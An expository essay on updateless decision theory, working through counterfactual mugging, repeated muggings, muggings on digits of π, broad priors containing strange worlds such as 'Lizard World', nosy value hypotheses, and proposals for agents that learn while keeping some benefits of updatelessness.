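Dai allows an agent to ignore a world if the agent's observations don't occur there and the world's outcome doesn't depend on what the agent would do after making them. In counterfactual mugging, the heads world meets only the first condition. The agent never sees tails in that world, but the outcome there depends on what the agent would do on seeing tails. The agent therefore has to count the heads world at its full prior weight.

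Let h be the prior probability of heads. The policy of paying is worth

$10,000h − $100(1 − h),

which is positive when h is greater than 1/101, or about 0.0099. An agent with h = 0.1 values the policy at $910 and pays. An agent with h = 0.001 values it at −$89.90 and refuses.

After seeing tails once, both agents give heads a probability of zero, so they agree completely about how the coin landed. Updateful agents would both refuse to pay at this point, but these updateless agents still disagree about whether to pay because their choices never depended on those posteriors.

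Further evidence that the coin landed tails doesn't help. Suppose that after tails the agent may see a recording of the toss, and call this observation e. The agent's policy can prescribe a separate action for e, so Omega's prediction has to allow for e too. Let us assume that Omega gives e the same probability that it really has after tails. Then paying on e is worth

P(e | tails) × [$10,000h − $100(1 − h)].

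The new factor multiplies the gain and the loss equally, so the threshold stays at 1/101. However many times the agents watch the recording, they come no closer to making the same decision.

### Step 3: evidence that linked worlds share

Now suppose that both agents watched some earlier tosses of the same coin, and write s for the results. Omega, if the coin lands heads, predicts what the agent would do on tails after those same results. The policy of paying on tails after s is worth

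P(heads) × P(s | heads) × $10,000 − P(tails) × P(s | tails) × $100,

where "heads" and "tails" refer to the toss that Omega uses. The agent therefore pays if

[P(heads) / P(tails)] × [P(s | heads) / P(s | tails)] > 1/100.

The left-hand side is the odds of heads that Bayes's rule gives after seeing s. An updateful agent would multiply these odds once more, for seeing that the coin landed tails, and would get zero. The updateless agent skips this step, because the heads world counts even though the agent can't see tails there.

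For example, suppose the agents know that the coin is either fair or a trick coin that lands heads once in a thousand tosses. One agent gives the fair coin a probability of 0.2, which makes its probability of heads about 0.1. The other gives it 0.001, which makes its probability of heads about 0.0015. With no earlier tosses as evidence, the first would pay Omega on tails and the second would refuse. If they have seen one earlier toss land heads, the second agent's probability of heads on the next toss rises to about 0.17, and both would pay. If they have instead seen four tosses all land tails, the first agent's probability falls to about 0.009, just below the threshold, and both would refuse.

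In this example, four tails before Omega's toss can stop an agent from paying, but a fifth tails, on the toss that Omega uses, can't. The linked worlds share the first four results, because the agent would have seen them however Omega's toss came out. Those worlds differ in the fifth result.

Evidence that all the linked worlds share therefore washes out an updateless agent's prior, but evidence that separates them does not. If two agents agree on what is possible and see enough of the shared evidence, the convergence theorems still imply that they will give nearly the same relative weights to the linked worlds. They will then make the same choice unless those weights are very close to the threshold.

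This rule follows from UDT's formula, but the literature on UDT does not seem to state it in quite this form. Dai's remark about which programs an agent can ignore contains the first two steps, and a review posted under Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) nearly states the third. The reviewer argues that nobody can be perfectly updateless and also learn, because learning means eventually moving to something like a posterior, which conflicts with staying forever entangled with a counterfactual world. This is right about evidence that separates linked worlds, but a perfectly updateless agent learns from shared evidence as well as anyone.

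Evidence counts as shared when it tells the agent something about the worlds on both sides of the link, even if it arrives after the toss. Suppose that after tails the agent finds Omega's bank statement and learns that Omega could never have paid the $10,000. Omega is poor in the heads world too. If Omega's prediction allowed for the agent making this discovery, then paying after the discovery wins nothing on heads and loses $100 on tails, so an updateless agent keeps its money.

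Shared evidence also helps with a difficulty that Demski raises about decision problems in general. A problem such as the mugging usually comes with stated probabilities, and people assume that the agent's prior matches them, but a real agent must learn from experience that coins are roughly fair and that Omega keeps its word. An updateless agent can learn both from a public record that would have been the same whichever way this coin fell. Demski also requires that nothing else in the prior interferes. This is harder to meet, because a broad prior may include worlds linked to every situation the agent could face, which would leave little evidence that all the relevant worlds share.

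### The same coin every week

Demski describes a case in which the agent has plenty of time to regret its prior. Omega tosses a coin once, it lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. The agent pays. A week later Omega asks for another $100 based on the same toss, and says it will do so every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated what the agent does after tails and paid the agent $10,000 for each week in which the simulated agent paid $100.

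Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments, that each dollar is worth as much as the last, and that the agent discounts later weeks so that the total stays finite. If a dollar next week is worth δ times a dollar now, with δ slightly below 1, then according to the prior, the policy of paying in week t adds an expected δ^t × $4,950, counting the first week as week 0. This is positive for every t, so the best policy is to pay every week. Policies of paying in only some weeks are worth less than always paying but more than always refusing. Demski treats the choice between paying forever and refusing forever as the original mugging with larger sums.

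By the hundredth week the agent has handed over $10,000 and received nothing. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by then. But the agent has learned nothing from Omega's visits that bears on the decision. It knew in the first week that the coin had landed tails, and each later visit only confirms this. This evidence all belongs to the tails side of the link, so it cancels as the recording did. Two agents with priors of 0.1 and 0.001 for heads will choose differently in the first week and in every week after that. After ten years the one that pays will be $52,000 poorer than the other.

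An agent that always pays on tails can expect to gain $257,400 over 52 weeks, whether Omega tosses one fair coin for the whole year or a fresh one each week, but the risk of losing money is very different. With a single coin, half of such agents gain $520,000 and the other half lose $5,200. With fresh coins, one head covers a whole year of payments, so an agent loses money only if all 52 tosses land tails, which has a chance of less than one in a quadrillion. Agents who pay with fresh coins therefore get rich in the actual world, and they can see that their policy works without caring about counterfactual worlds.

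A new toss each week also lets agents learn. Earlier results are the same whether this week's toss lands heads or tails, so they are shared evidence about how often Omega's coins land heads. In the trick coin example, suppose Omega tosses the same coin again each week. The agent that starts out refusing will begin to pay after the first head if it comes within the first five weeks. After a longer run of tails, the agent needs to see more than one head. Demski says in a footnote that he wants a learning agent to eventually learn to hand over the $100 when the tosses are independent.

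Even an updateful agent has a reason to pay in future weeks if a new coin is tossed each week. Having seen tails, it will refuse to pay this week, but it would commit now to paying from next week on. With a single coin it has no such reason, because the coin has already been tossed.

### Is it a problem to pay forever?

Several people who commented on Demski's post had no objection to paying every week. One compared this to a mugging in which Omega appears only once but asks for a recurring payment. Another calculated the stakes for someone with 50 more years to live, using daily payments instead of weekly ones. At $100 a day, the agent would lose $1.825 million on tails or gain $182.5 million on heads. The commenter's own figures were ten times too small, but their ratio was the same, and the commenter thought it a good bet. A third asked why Demski repeated the mugging instead of raising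 the stakes of a single one, since the agent learns nothing relevant as the weeks go by.

I think the comparison with a recurring bill works against anyone who is happy to pay the first $100 and only later has second thoughts. If paying $5,200 at once on tails is acceptable in return for an even chance of $520,000, then paying it in 52 weekly instalments should be too. People may well find the instalments harder to bear, because each week they remember the earlier losses and have to decide again, but UDT's formula doesn't take human patience into account.

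A person who is sure that paying in week 100 would be foolish, and who sees that nothing has changed since week 1, may instead conclude that the first payment was a mistake too. The weekly mugging therefore does little to persuade anyone who doesn't already share Demski's unease. Demski conceded this in the comments and said that another of his examples, about a prior that contains strange worlds, makes the point better. He also sketches rules under which an agent would pay for a while and then stop, though these rules lose some of what makes UDT attractive.

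The commenter who worked out the 50-year stakes had one reservation, about the honesty of someone who doesn't mention future payments in advance. An updateless agent can take this into account. If Omega's conduct suggests that it is a swindler who would have paid nothing on heads, that is evidence about the heads outcome as well as the tails one. With a fair coin, the agent should stop paying once what it has learned about Omega puts the probability that Omega would have kept its promise below 1%. UDT pays forever in Demski's case only because the case rules out any such discovery.

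### A digit of π

The mugging on a digit of π comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). In it, Omega asks for the $100 because the 10,000th decimal digit, 8, is even. An odd digit replaces heads in the coin version.

An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may reasonably assign a probability of 1/2 to its being even and 1/2 to its being odd, since about half the known digits of π are even. The agent then calculates the digit and finds that it is 8. Whether this should change its decision depends on how Omega makes its prediction, and Nesov compares two methods.

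Suppose first that Omega runs a copy of the agent and lets it calculate the digit itself. An agent that hands over the money only when it calculates an odd digit keeps its $100 if the digit is even. If the digit is odd, the copy also finds that it is odd and hands over the money, so Omega pays the agent $10,000. What the agent would do on finding an even digit doesn't affect the prize, so the two cases are not linked as the mugging requires, and the agent loses no money by trusting its calculation.

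In Nesov's version, Omega alters the copy, replacing the part that calculates the digit with the false answer "even", and then watches what the copy does. An agent that pays only when it finds an odd digit now wins nothing when the digit is odd, because the altered copy believes the digit is even and refuses. To win the prize, an agent must be willing to pay after an apparently sound calculation has shown that the digit is even. The two cases are linked just as heads and tails were, and the threshold is again 1/101. The calculation appears to give "even" in both cases, so an updateless agent that started at 1/2 pays however often it checks its working.

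Dai objected in the comments that this kind of alteration has no single correct result. He asked what Omega would do if the question were whether 0 is odd. What an agent "would do if 1 were even" depends on how Omega's program carries out the change, and an agent that knew the program would rewrite itself to suit it. If such problems count, Dai argued, no decision procedure can be reflectively stable. He accepted that there is a definite answer to what the agent would do if someone *told* it that the digit was even, because Omega can run the agent on that input. Nesov replied that the difference is one of degree. Omega can change an agent's belief about the 10,000th digit of π without disturbing much, because little else the agent knows depends on it, whereas a belief that 1 is even would affect almost everything.

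*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers what follows if the problem does make sense. An AI willing to bet on digits of π has something like a prior over mathematical facts. Reflective stability then seems to require that the AI never change this prior and keep paying Omega even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. A commenter replied that the mugging is not well defined when it depends on a mathematical fact.

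An agent also faces a practical limit on how updateless it can be about mathematics. It has to calculate to find the best policy, and it acts on the results without having planned a response to each possible one. In *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, Diffractor calls these results "unplanned observations" and points out that versions of the agent that have made different observations can disagree about what their actions affect, and so work against one another. The agent could try to plan for these results too, but each further yes-or-no result doubles the number of situations its policy must cover, so at some point it has to accept a result simply because it has calculated it.

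Demski also considers a version of the weekly mugging that uses a digit of π instead of a coin, and expects it to trouble some readers who would pay forever on the coin. One commenter would pay every time on the coin but leaned towards never paying on the digit, because a world in which the digit was different would conflict with other things he knows. Another suggested paying until the day the agent would have worked out the digit if Omega had never mentioned it. The reviewer of Demski's post wants agents to keep their prior about physical facts such as coins, but to learn about logic in the ordinary way. The reviewer expects that such agents would eventually learn in roughly Demski's sense, but has not yet proved it.

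## What happens when the prior contains strange worlds?

An updateless agent that has learned to trust Omega still pays on tails only if nothing else in its prior gives it a stronger reason to refuse. Demski doubts that this condition often holds (*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*). If the agent had to learn about Omega from experience, its prior must have included far more worlds than the mugging's two, and in some of the others the outcome may depend on whether it pays when Omega asks for $100.

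### Why a learner needs a broad prior

No evidence can raise a probability of zero, so Ann, who was certain that her coin was fair, could never learn otherwise. A designer who doesn't know what kind of world an agent will face therefore has good reason to rule out as little as possible at the start.

The best-known broad prior is Solomonoff's, which is based on a universal computer with random input. Each program that the computer could run describes a world, and each extra binary digit in a program's length halves its weight, so a program 20 digits longer than another has about a millionth of its weight. Simple worlds get most of the total weight, but every world that a program can describe gets some. No computer can calculate the exact weights, so a real agent could only approximate them. The prior is attractive because an agent that updates on it will come to predict its observations well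 if they follow any pattern that a program could produce.

A prior this broad inevitably includes many absurd worlds. An updateful agent soon rules out most of them. Once it sees one moon, for example, it stops considering worlds with three. An updateless agent gives the three-moon worlds the same weight forever, but this matters only if something in them depends on what the agent does in a world with one moon.

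### Lizard World

Demski imagines a prior that assigns 50% probability to Earth and 50% to a place called Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward an agent if its policy, including what it would have done on Earth, is the one an updateful agent would follow. They exempt behaviour aimed at winning this reward. Without the exemption, no agent could earn the reward on purpose, because an agent that refuses Omega to please the lizards is giving something up for a world it knows it isn't in, which an updateful agent wouldn't do. The lizards' offer is another counterfactual mugging, with the lizards in Omega's place.

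Let ε be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the reward in dollars. Suppose that on Earth the agent is sure to face Omega once, with a fair coin. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on Earth and forfeits R in Lizard World, so the agent refuses when

εR > (1 − ε) × $4,950.

At ε = 0.5, any reward above $4,950 is enough. If Lizard World has a probability of one in a million, the reward has to exceed about $4.95 billion. Both figures assume that every dollar is worth as much as the last and that utility has no upper limit.

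The required reward also depends on how often the agent expects to meet Omega. If it expects N muggings on Earth, and the lizards pay only if it refuses every time, the required reward is N times as large. At ε = 0.5, a year of weekly muggings, each with a new coin flip, raises the required reward to $257,400. If the agent has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever meeting Omega, the required reward falls to $4.95.

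On Earth, the agent never sees a lizard. An updateful agent could forget about lizards after a few minutes there, and it would refuse Omega anyway for its own reasons. The updateless agent is just as sure that it isn't in Lizard World, but all its evidence for this distinguishes between the two linked worlds, so ε keeps its full weight in the expected utility sum.

Refusing to pay Omega is no disaster, and some readers would refuse anyway. But the lizards reward updateful behaviour, and a broad prior would also contain worlds that reward many other kinds of behaviour. Creatures in one such world might reward people for having burned their savings on Earth. An agent that would lose $L by obeying them obeys when εR > (1 − ε)L. Demski worries that an agent with a broad prior would end up following "random imperatives from imaginary Lizards".

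Dividing the prior between two places also flatters Earth. Under Solomonoff's prior the real world has only a minute share of the total weight, as does any other world with much detail in it. What decides the matter is the ratio between the two shares, since the agent refuses when

[P(Lizard World) / P(Earth)] × R > $4,950.

If the shortest program for Lizard World is 20 binary digits longer than Earth's, the reward must exceed about $5.2 billion, but if it is ten digits shorter, $4.84 is enough. Nobody knows the length of either program. A program can specify a large reward without being long, because a few symbols can express an enormous number. Without a ceiling on utility, rewards can therefore grow much faster than the weights of the worlds that offer them shrink, and the sum over worlds may not converge.

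### Do ordinary Bayesians have the same trouble?

In a comment on the essay, Dai asked whether this problem was peculiar to UDT. An ordinary Bayesian might start out thinking it likely that a god who never otherwise intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples. That person will never eat apples. Dai saw no difference in principle between this and refusing Omega for the lizards' sake, and he suggested that a reasonable prior, whatever that turns out to mean, would give such gods and lizards very little probability.

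Demski agreed that the point was important but thought UDT was in a worse position. An updateless agent has both Dai's problem with the god and the problem with the lizards, and he considered the lizard problem harder to solve. He listed three remedies that an updateful agent can use for the problem with the god.

A hypothesis about a god comes with a likelihood function, which gives the probability of each observation if the hypothesis is true, so evidence can count against it. When a predicted miracle fails to happen, the hypothesis becomes less probable. An updateless agent's posterior for Lizard World falls to zero in the same way, but the agent's choice depends on its prior.

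Another is simplicity. Demski mostly trusts a prior that favours short descriptions to handle hypotheses about gods, either because the simple ones have sensible likelihood functions or because the others need extra description and so start with less weight. The apple god, for instance, requires a full description of the ordinary world plus a clause about apples and the afterlife. But Lizard World may not need a clause about Earth, because the lizards could be rewarding behaviour in a vast range of worlds, and a program that runs through all of them can be shorter than one that picks out a single planet.

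The last remedy is correction by a teacher. The teacher can tell an updateful agent that it has overvalued going without apples, and the agent can learn more sensible expectations. Demski is considering agents that get such feedback only some of the time. But an updateless agent treats the teacher's verdict as one more observation made on Earth, which doesn't reduce the weight it gives to a world where nobody gave that verdict.

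The first remedy does not help with Dai's example. A god who never intervenes makes every observation exactly as probable as it would be without him, so no evidence counts against him and only the second and third remedies are of any use. Demski's comparison still holds in general. An updateful agent has to worry only about strange hypotheses that fit everything it has seen, and further observations can rule out more of these. An updateless agent also has to deal with the ones its observations have ruled out.

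### Would opposite worlds cancel out?

Another commenter replied that for every world where lizards reward some act on Earth, the prior may contain another where lizards punish it. The strange worlds affect the agent's choice only if one kind outweighs the other. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case when he wrote that an updateless agent with a broad prior would probably fail to learn. He still thought the rewards and punishments were unlikely to cancel completely. Unless the prior's designer had addressed the problem carefully, he expected many situations in which other possibilities would influence the agent more than what it knew about its own branch.

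The larger the rewards in these worlds, the more exactly they must cancel. Suppose that one Lizard World pays $1 trillion to agents that refuse Omega, another pays about the same to agents that hand over the money, and each has a probability of one in a million. Each then contributes about $1 million to the sum, so the $4,950 at stake on Earth decides the matter only if the two contributions agree to within half of 1%. Under Solomonoff's prior, one extra bit in the program for either world would halve that world's weight and destroy the balance. An agent that could calculate such a prior would have no reason to expect so close a match.

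The reply is more convincing for an agent that can't calculate which action the strange worlds favor overall. Such an agent may reasonably treat their combined effect as zero and get on with the problem in front of it, as people do with apple gods. But this works only while the agent remains ignorant, since an argument that one kind of lizard has a slightly shorter description would be enough to bring the problem back.

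### Limited computing power and bounded utility

One reader of the essay went further, arguing that an agent with limited computing power should not spend it on Lizard World, because many other worlds are both more probable and easier to think about. If the lizards have computers like ours, they are unlikely to spend time on us either. If their computers are vastly better, we couldn't work out what they want, and they would have little to gain from trying to influence us. On this view, an agent's updateless choices should respond only to a narrow set of possibilities, such as dilemmas with other people on the same planet, until it has no problems left to solve on Earth.

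Demski also suggests in a footnote that a realistic version of UDT might limit the links between worlds without any special rule. A link exists only in the agent's beliefs, in the sense that the agent must think Omega's simulation reflects what it would really have done, and a limited agent can hold only so many such beliefs at once.

Neither argument fully answers Demski's own example, which is easy to understand. The agent doesn't need to simulate the lizards to know what they reward, since the hypothesis already includes that. The lizards also don't need an ulterior motive for rewarding updateful behaviour, because they value it for itself. Limits on computation protect an agent from worlds it never thinks about, but they offer less protection from a world that someone has just described to it.

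A ceiling on utility gives more definite protection. Suppose that nothing can be worth more to the agent than $1 million is now. With a prior split between Earth and Lizard World, ε then has to exceed about 0.005 before the agent refuses, so a one-in-a-million Lizard World has no effect, however large a reward the lizards promise. In a broad prior, however, the ratio of weights matters, and Lizard World needs only about 1/200 of Earth's weight. It would have enough even if its program were seven binary digits longer than Earth's. The ceiling therefore stops far-fetched worlds with astronomical rewards from affecting the agent's choice, but not strange worlds that are roughly as simple as the real one.

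Demski also considers how a ceiling affects lizards that reward behaviour in many worlds at once. If they divide a limited reward among a thousand worlds, conduct on Earth affects only a thousandth of it. But they could instead give the whole reward only to agents that refuse every such mugging in every world. Paying one mugger on Earth would then forfeit all of it, so the ceiling would no longer reduce the effect of conduct on Earth.

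### A good reason, or only a reason from the prior?

Some defenders of UDT will see nothing here to fix. Demski presents their view in an imaginary dialogue, where a critic tells him that UDT departs from the best play within a branch only when it has a good reason. If the prior puts 50% on Lizard World, refusing Omega on Earth and handing over $100 on tails are both good bets that happened to turn out badly. Anyone who accepts handing over the $100 needs a reason to object to refusing Omega.

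Demski answers that a reason drawn from the prior is good only if the prior deserves trust, which textbook problems stipulate. The critic replies that an agent has to trust its own prior, which is the best description of reality it has. He cites an argument by the philosopher Ben Levinstein that an agent that rates possible beliefs by the decisions they would lead to will tend to rate its own beliefs highest.

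Demski says that argument covers only alternatives that the agent can write out in full. Alice may think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are. The critic accepts this but says Alice can benefit without a new prior, because with her present one she would already rely on Bob's beliefs once she learned them. Demski objects that she would have to consider every set of beliefs Bob might have, and if his picture of the world is as large as hers, she may not be able to hold all those possibilities in her head.

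In the comments, however, Dai wasn't sure that priors are subjective, and he thought philosophers had yet to settle what they should contain. If he is right, an agent that obeys lizards has a bad prior, and the solution is to think harder about priors rather than change how the agent uses evidence. Demski agreed that the problems of choosing a prior and using evidence are very closely related. Dai's solution works if somebody can remove the lizards from the prior before the agent adopts its policy. But a person who realizes only after years of experience that part of their original prior was nonsense still needs to be allowed to stop acting on it.

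### Nosy neighbours

The dialogue's next example is about people who have narrowed their own prior to two candidates. They can't tell which is theirs, but an AI they are about to build could. They would surely want the AI to find out and act on the right one. The LessWrong user cousin_it didn't see why this should require updating. Suppose that one of two envelopes holds $100, the other costs whoever opens it $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which. If an ordinary UDT agent has time, it does the calculation and opens the one with the $100. Otherwise it opens neither, because opening one at random has an expected value of −$4,950.

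In reply, Demski turned to an agent that is unsure what to value. Human values come down either to puppies or to rainbows, each with a probability of 50%, and the AI will soon observe enough to tell which. In the puppy world, filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 and filling it with rainbows is worth nothing. In the rainbow world, rainbows are worth 100 and puppies nothing. The lower figure reflects the greater difficulty of making puppies. Making whatever the observed world calls for is worth

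0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95.

Always making rainbows is worth 50, and always making puppies is worth 45. The updateless AI therefore looks first and then acts on what it finds, as cousin_it expected.

The result changes if the two hypotheses are what Diffractor named "nosy neighbours". A hypothesis about values is nosy if its truth would make outcomes matter even in worlds where it is false. Under the nosy puppy hypothesis, people who value puppies also want puppies in the world where people value rainbows. Demski supposes that they want puppies there exactly as much as in their own world, and that people who value rainbows likewise want rainbows equally in both worlds.

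| Policy | Expected value with ordinary hypotheses | Expected value with nosy hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Make what the observed world's people value | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what the other world's people value | 0 | 95 |

With nosy hypotheses, a policy of always making rainbows scores 100 in each of the two worlds if rainbows are the true value. That total of 200 has a probability of 50%, so the policy's expected score is 100, while looking first still scores 95. The AI therefore fills the universe with rainbows even when it can tell within seconds that it is in the puppy world.

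This is a counterfactual mugging with values in place of money. In the puppy world, the AI gives up 90 units of what people there want, in exchange for 100 units in a world it knows isn't real. These terms are much worse than Omega's, which offered a hundred times the stake. They are closer to the mugging with a $101 prize, which only an agent with nearly full concern for the other branch would accept.

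The result in this example therefore depends on how nosy the hypotheses are. Suppose that rainbows in the puppy world count for only a fraction n of what they count for in the rainbow world. Under the prior, making puppies in the puppy world is then worth 0.5 × 90 = 45, and making rainbows there is worth 0.5 × n × 100 = 50n, so making rainbows is better only if n is above 0.9. If rainbows were worth 900 instead of 100, any n above 0.1 would be enough.

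The result also depends on which hypothesis is nosy. If only the rainbow hypothesis is nosy, always making rainbows still scores 100 and looking first scores 95. If only the puppy hypothesis is, looking first wins by 95 to 90.

An earlier discussion of the problem suggested that each hypothesis might have a fixed amount of concern to spread across worlds, so a nosy hypothesis would care less about its own world. A nosy rainbow hypothesis would then value rainbows at 50 in each world. Against an ordinary puppy hypothesis, looking first would score 70 and always making rainbows would score 50, so the AI would once again learn. But if both hypotheses are nosy, every score in the last column halves, and always making rainbows still scores highest.

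### Do nosy values make sense?

Cousin_it asked what it could mean to value paperclips even in the world where one values staples. Demski answered that his case didn't need such hypotheses to make sense, because a broad prior is full of nonsense that an agent can only remove by learning. He added that they could make sense if a person who actually values paperclips wants paperclips to exist even in a world where that person would have preferred staples.

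*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) argues more fully that an agent's score for the puppy world can depend on the rainbow world. A utility function scores one world at a time, but one world can contain facts about another. Somebody in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world. If mathematical statements are true or false at all, mathematics also contains descriptions of both worlds, or good approximations of them. People already have values of this kind if they care what happens in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by simple rules, even where no computer is running it. The same dependence can arise from beliefs alone, if the agent thinks that Omega creates or destroys puppies in the puppy world according to what the agent would do in the rainbow world.

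Some everyday moral views are nosy and others are not. Someone who avoids beef because cows have feelings has no reason to object to beef in a world where cows feel nothing, since that world lacks the fact that made eating it wrong. But someone who hates torture may well hope that there is none even in a world whose inhabitants have come to approve of it. Only people's attitudes differ there, and many people don't think that attitudes settle whether torture is wrong. Demski is similarly unwilling to give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, because human values may be nosy.

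If both hypotheses are nosy, the AI may be right to make rainbows everywhere. A commenter on *Geometric UDT* argued that when the values in each hypothesis apply equally to both worlds, the AI has no reason to find out which world it is in, and should make whichever of puppies or rainbows takes fewer resources. Demski agreed, provided that an even split between puppies and rainbows is the best account of what people want. If the split instead reflects people's uncertainty about what they truly value, then making rainbows in the puppy world is a catastrophe the AI could easily have avoided. The commenter replied that this distinction disappears when the hypotheses are nosy, because whichever is true, people want its values to prevail in both worlds, and the prior has already weighed the two.

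The commenter is right that always making rainbows has a higher expected score under the prior than looking first, 100 to 95. But Demski wants a guarantee that an agent which can discover people's true values won't ignore them. Always making rainbows scores 200 if rainbows are the true value and nothing if puppies are, while looking first scores at least 90 either way.

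## Can an agent learn and keep the benefits of updatelessness?

An agent that updates on everything it sees will soon stop worrying about lizards, but it will also refuse to pay Omega and miss the prize. Demski and several others have looked for a rule that lets evidence settle some questions but still has the agent pay when a coin lands tails. The weekly mugging on a single coin is a good test of these rules because an updateless agent pays every week forever and an updateful agent never pays.

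### Updating after a delay

Let P0 be an agent's prior, and let Pn be that prior updated on the agent's first n observations. An updateless agent always uses P0, while an updateful agent uses Pt at time t. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski describes a rule called Eventual Learning, under which the agent at time t follows the policy that UDT recommends for the prior P_f(t). The index f(t) never decreases, and it grows without bound. If f(t) lags behind t, the agent has updated on its older observations but not on its most recent ones.

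Suppose f(t) is t/10, rounded down, and Omega shows the agent in week 1 that the coin landed tails. For nine weeks f(t) is 0, so the agent uses P0 and pays each week, losing $900 in total. In week 10, f(t) reaches 1. The agent now uses a prior updated on tails, which gives the heads world no weight, so it never pays again. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have foreseen nine payments and paid out $90,000.

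| f(t), rounded down | Payments on tails | Total loss on tails | Total prize on heads | Expected value under P0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| t/10 | 9 | $900 | $90,000 | $44,550 |
| t/100 | 99 | $9,900 | $990,000 | $490,050 |

If Omega tosses a fresh coin each week, the delay does no harm. The toss in week t is observation t, and f(t) is always smaller than t, so the agent never treats this week's toss as settled. By week 100 it has updated on the first ten tosses, and its policy can still respond to the later ones as shared evidence. It therefore learns how often the coins land heads and keeps paying if the frequency is high enough.

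In a single mugging, the agent pays if Omega asks straight after the toss. But if Omega shows the agent the coin in week 1 and first asks for money in week 10, the agent refuses, and a predictor who foresees this pays nothing on heads.

The critic in Demski's dialogue objects that such an agent is dynamically inconsistent. In week 1 it values each later payment at $4,950, so it would pay almost that much for a device that forced it to pay in week 10. Demski replies that an updateless agent with a broad prior may also want to rewrite itself, since it could notice, as he has, that nonsense in its prior will stop it from learning. But judged by P0, Lizard World isn't nonsense and deserves exactly the weight it has, so the reply works only for an agent that distrusts its prior from the start. Demski doesn't insist that every rational agent obey Eventual Learning, and he uses it mainly to show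 what UDT lacks.

His other condition, Learning-UDT, is meant to keep UDT intact. It requires that, for every n, the agent's decisions all eventually match what UDT would recommend with Pn as the prior. Demski clarified to a reader that the match must last once it begins, so an agent can't satisfy the condition by acting on each Pn for a while and then dropping it. Because the condition also covers P0, the agent must end up acting as an ordinary updateless agent would, and also as an updateless agent that started from P1, P2, or any later stage would.

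With fresh coins this is possible, because P0 and Pn both recommend paying in every week after week n. With a single coin it is impossible, because P0 recommends paying every week and P1 recommends refusing every week. Learning-UDT therefore requires a prior with no links that last forever. Demski leaves open whether such a prior could be broad enough for an agent to learn that it is in a mugging.

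### Revising the prior only for new ideas

A more cautious rule lets an agent change its prior when it thinks of a new possibility, but never in response to evidence. *Open-minded updatelessness* calls an agent closed-minded if it keeps to its original policy after thinking of a possibility it had missed. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had if it had thought of the possibility from the start, then follows the best policy under that prior. The essay raises the concern that an early AI might commit itself to a policy before it has thought of everything that matters.

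The essay's example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Alice plays against a predictor who moves first and foresees how she will respond to each move. Suppose she scores 1 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. If the predictor wants the best result for himself, her best policy is to drive straight whatever he does, because he will foresee this and swerve.

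Alice hasn't considered that a predictor might be "crazy" and dare no matter what. This one dares, and only then does the idea occur to her. If she is closed-minded, she dares too and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability p she should have given to crazy predictors before the game. A policy of always daring is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p.

A policy of swerving after a dare is worth −1, because the ordinary predictor will exploit it by daring. So Alice should swerve if p is above 2/11 (about 0.18), which it is if she regards the two types as equally likely. She is still updateless, because p is a probability from before the game. An updateful Alice would swerve after a dare however small p was.

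Other people can exploit open-mindedness. Suppose p is 0.3. An ordinary predictor can dare on purpose to make Alice think of crazy predictors, and she will swerve. She gets 2 points less against him than under her old policy, but 9 more against a crazy predictor, so she gains on average. *Open-minded updatelessness* also considers an agent that returns to its old policy whenever changing it would let an adversary benefit in this way. That agent can't be exploited, but at p = 0.3 its expected payoff is −2.3 instead of −1. The essay favours the exploitable version.

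A commenter asked what open-mindedness achieves if someone can still threaten the agent and wait for its awareness to grow. The reply was that Alice would also have chosen to swerve if she had known about crazy predictors all along, so open-mindedness leaves her no worse off than full awareness would. Another commenter thought she should reserve some probability for predictors she hasn't thought of. That would make her more careful at first, but it wouldn't tell her what to do once a specific possibility has occurred to her.

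She also needs a way to choose p. Some philosophers hold that a new possibility should leave the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. If Alice had given two types of predictor probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and now gives a third type 1/4, the first two would fall to 1/2 and 1/4. Others answer that discovering a possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Closed-minded agents have a different problem. A discovery may show that their plan can't be carried out, just as someone who learns a new rule in the middle of a board game may find that her planned move is illegal.

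Open-mindedness makes no difference to the weekly mugging. The agent always knew that the coin might land heads or tails, so it gets no new idea that would lead it to revise its prior, and it keeps paying forever. Open-mindedness may help more in Lizard World. One of the original proposers of open-minded updatelessness commented on Demski's essay that the first version also let an agent revise its prior after reflecting on how priors should be set. Such an agent could give lizards less weight if it found a good principle for doing so, even if no observation had prompted the search.

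An open-minded agent may still want to become closed-minded. This might save computation, or the agent might fear that later ideas will lead it to beliefs or preferences it now rejects. Other agents may also find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

In a later essay, *coherent care*, Demski returned to the problem of where priors come from. An agent can apply CDT or EDT using its current beliefs, preferences and options. To apply UDT, it also needs a prior, which the situation doesn't supply, and Demski considers this a real drawback of the theory. One possible remedy is for the agent to keep its prior alongside its posterior and revise both when its concepts change, which he describes as a form of open-minded updatelessness.

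### Letting an early stage of the agent choose

An agent can choose its policy before it learns something, instead of ignoring what it has learned. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) works this out for an agent that uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. Suppose the agent can run the inductor for n steps. After a much smaller number of steps, f(n), it uses its current beliefs to choose a policy, which specifies how to use the beliefs the inductor will have reached by step n.

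In a mugging on a digit of π, this agent pays if its early stage can't calculate the digit in f(n) steps, and refuses otherwise. A smaller f(n) makes it pay on easier digits, but it then chooses its policy with cruder beliefs and takes longer to arrive at sensible policies. Demski thinks this trade-off is real, and that an agent has to take crazier possibilities seriously to pay on easier facts.

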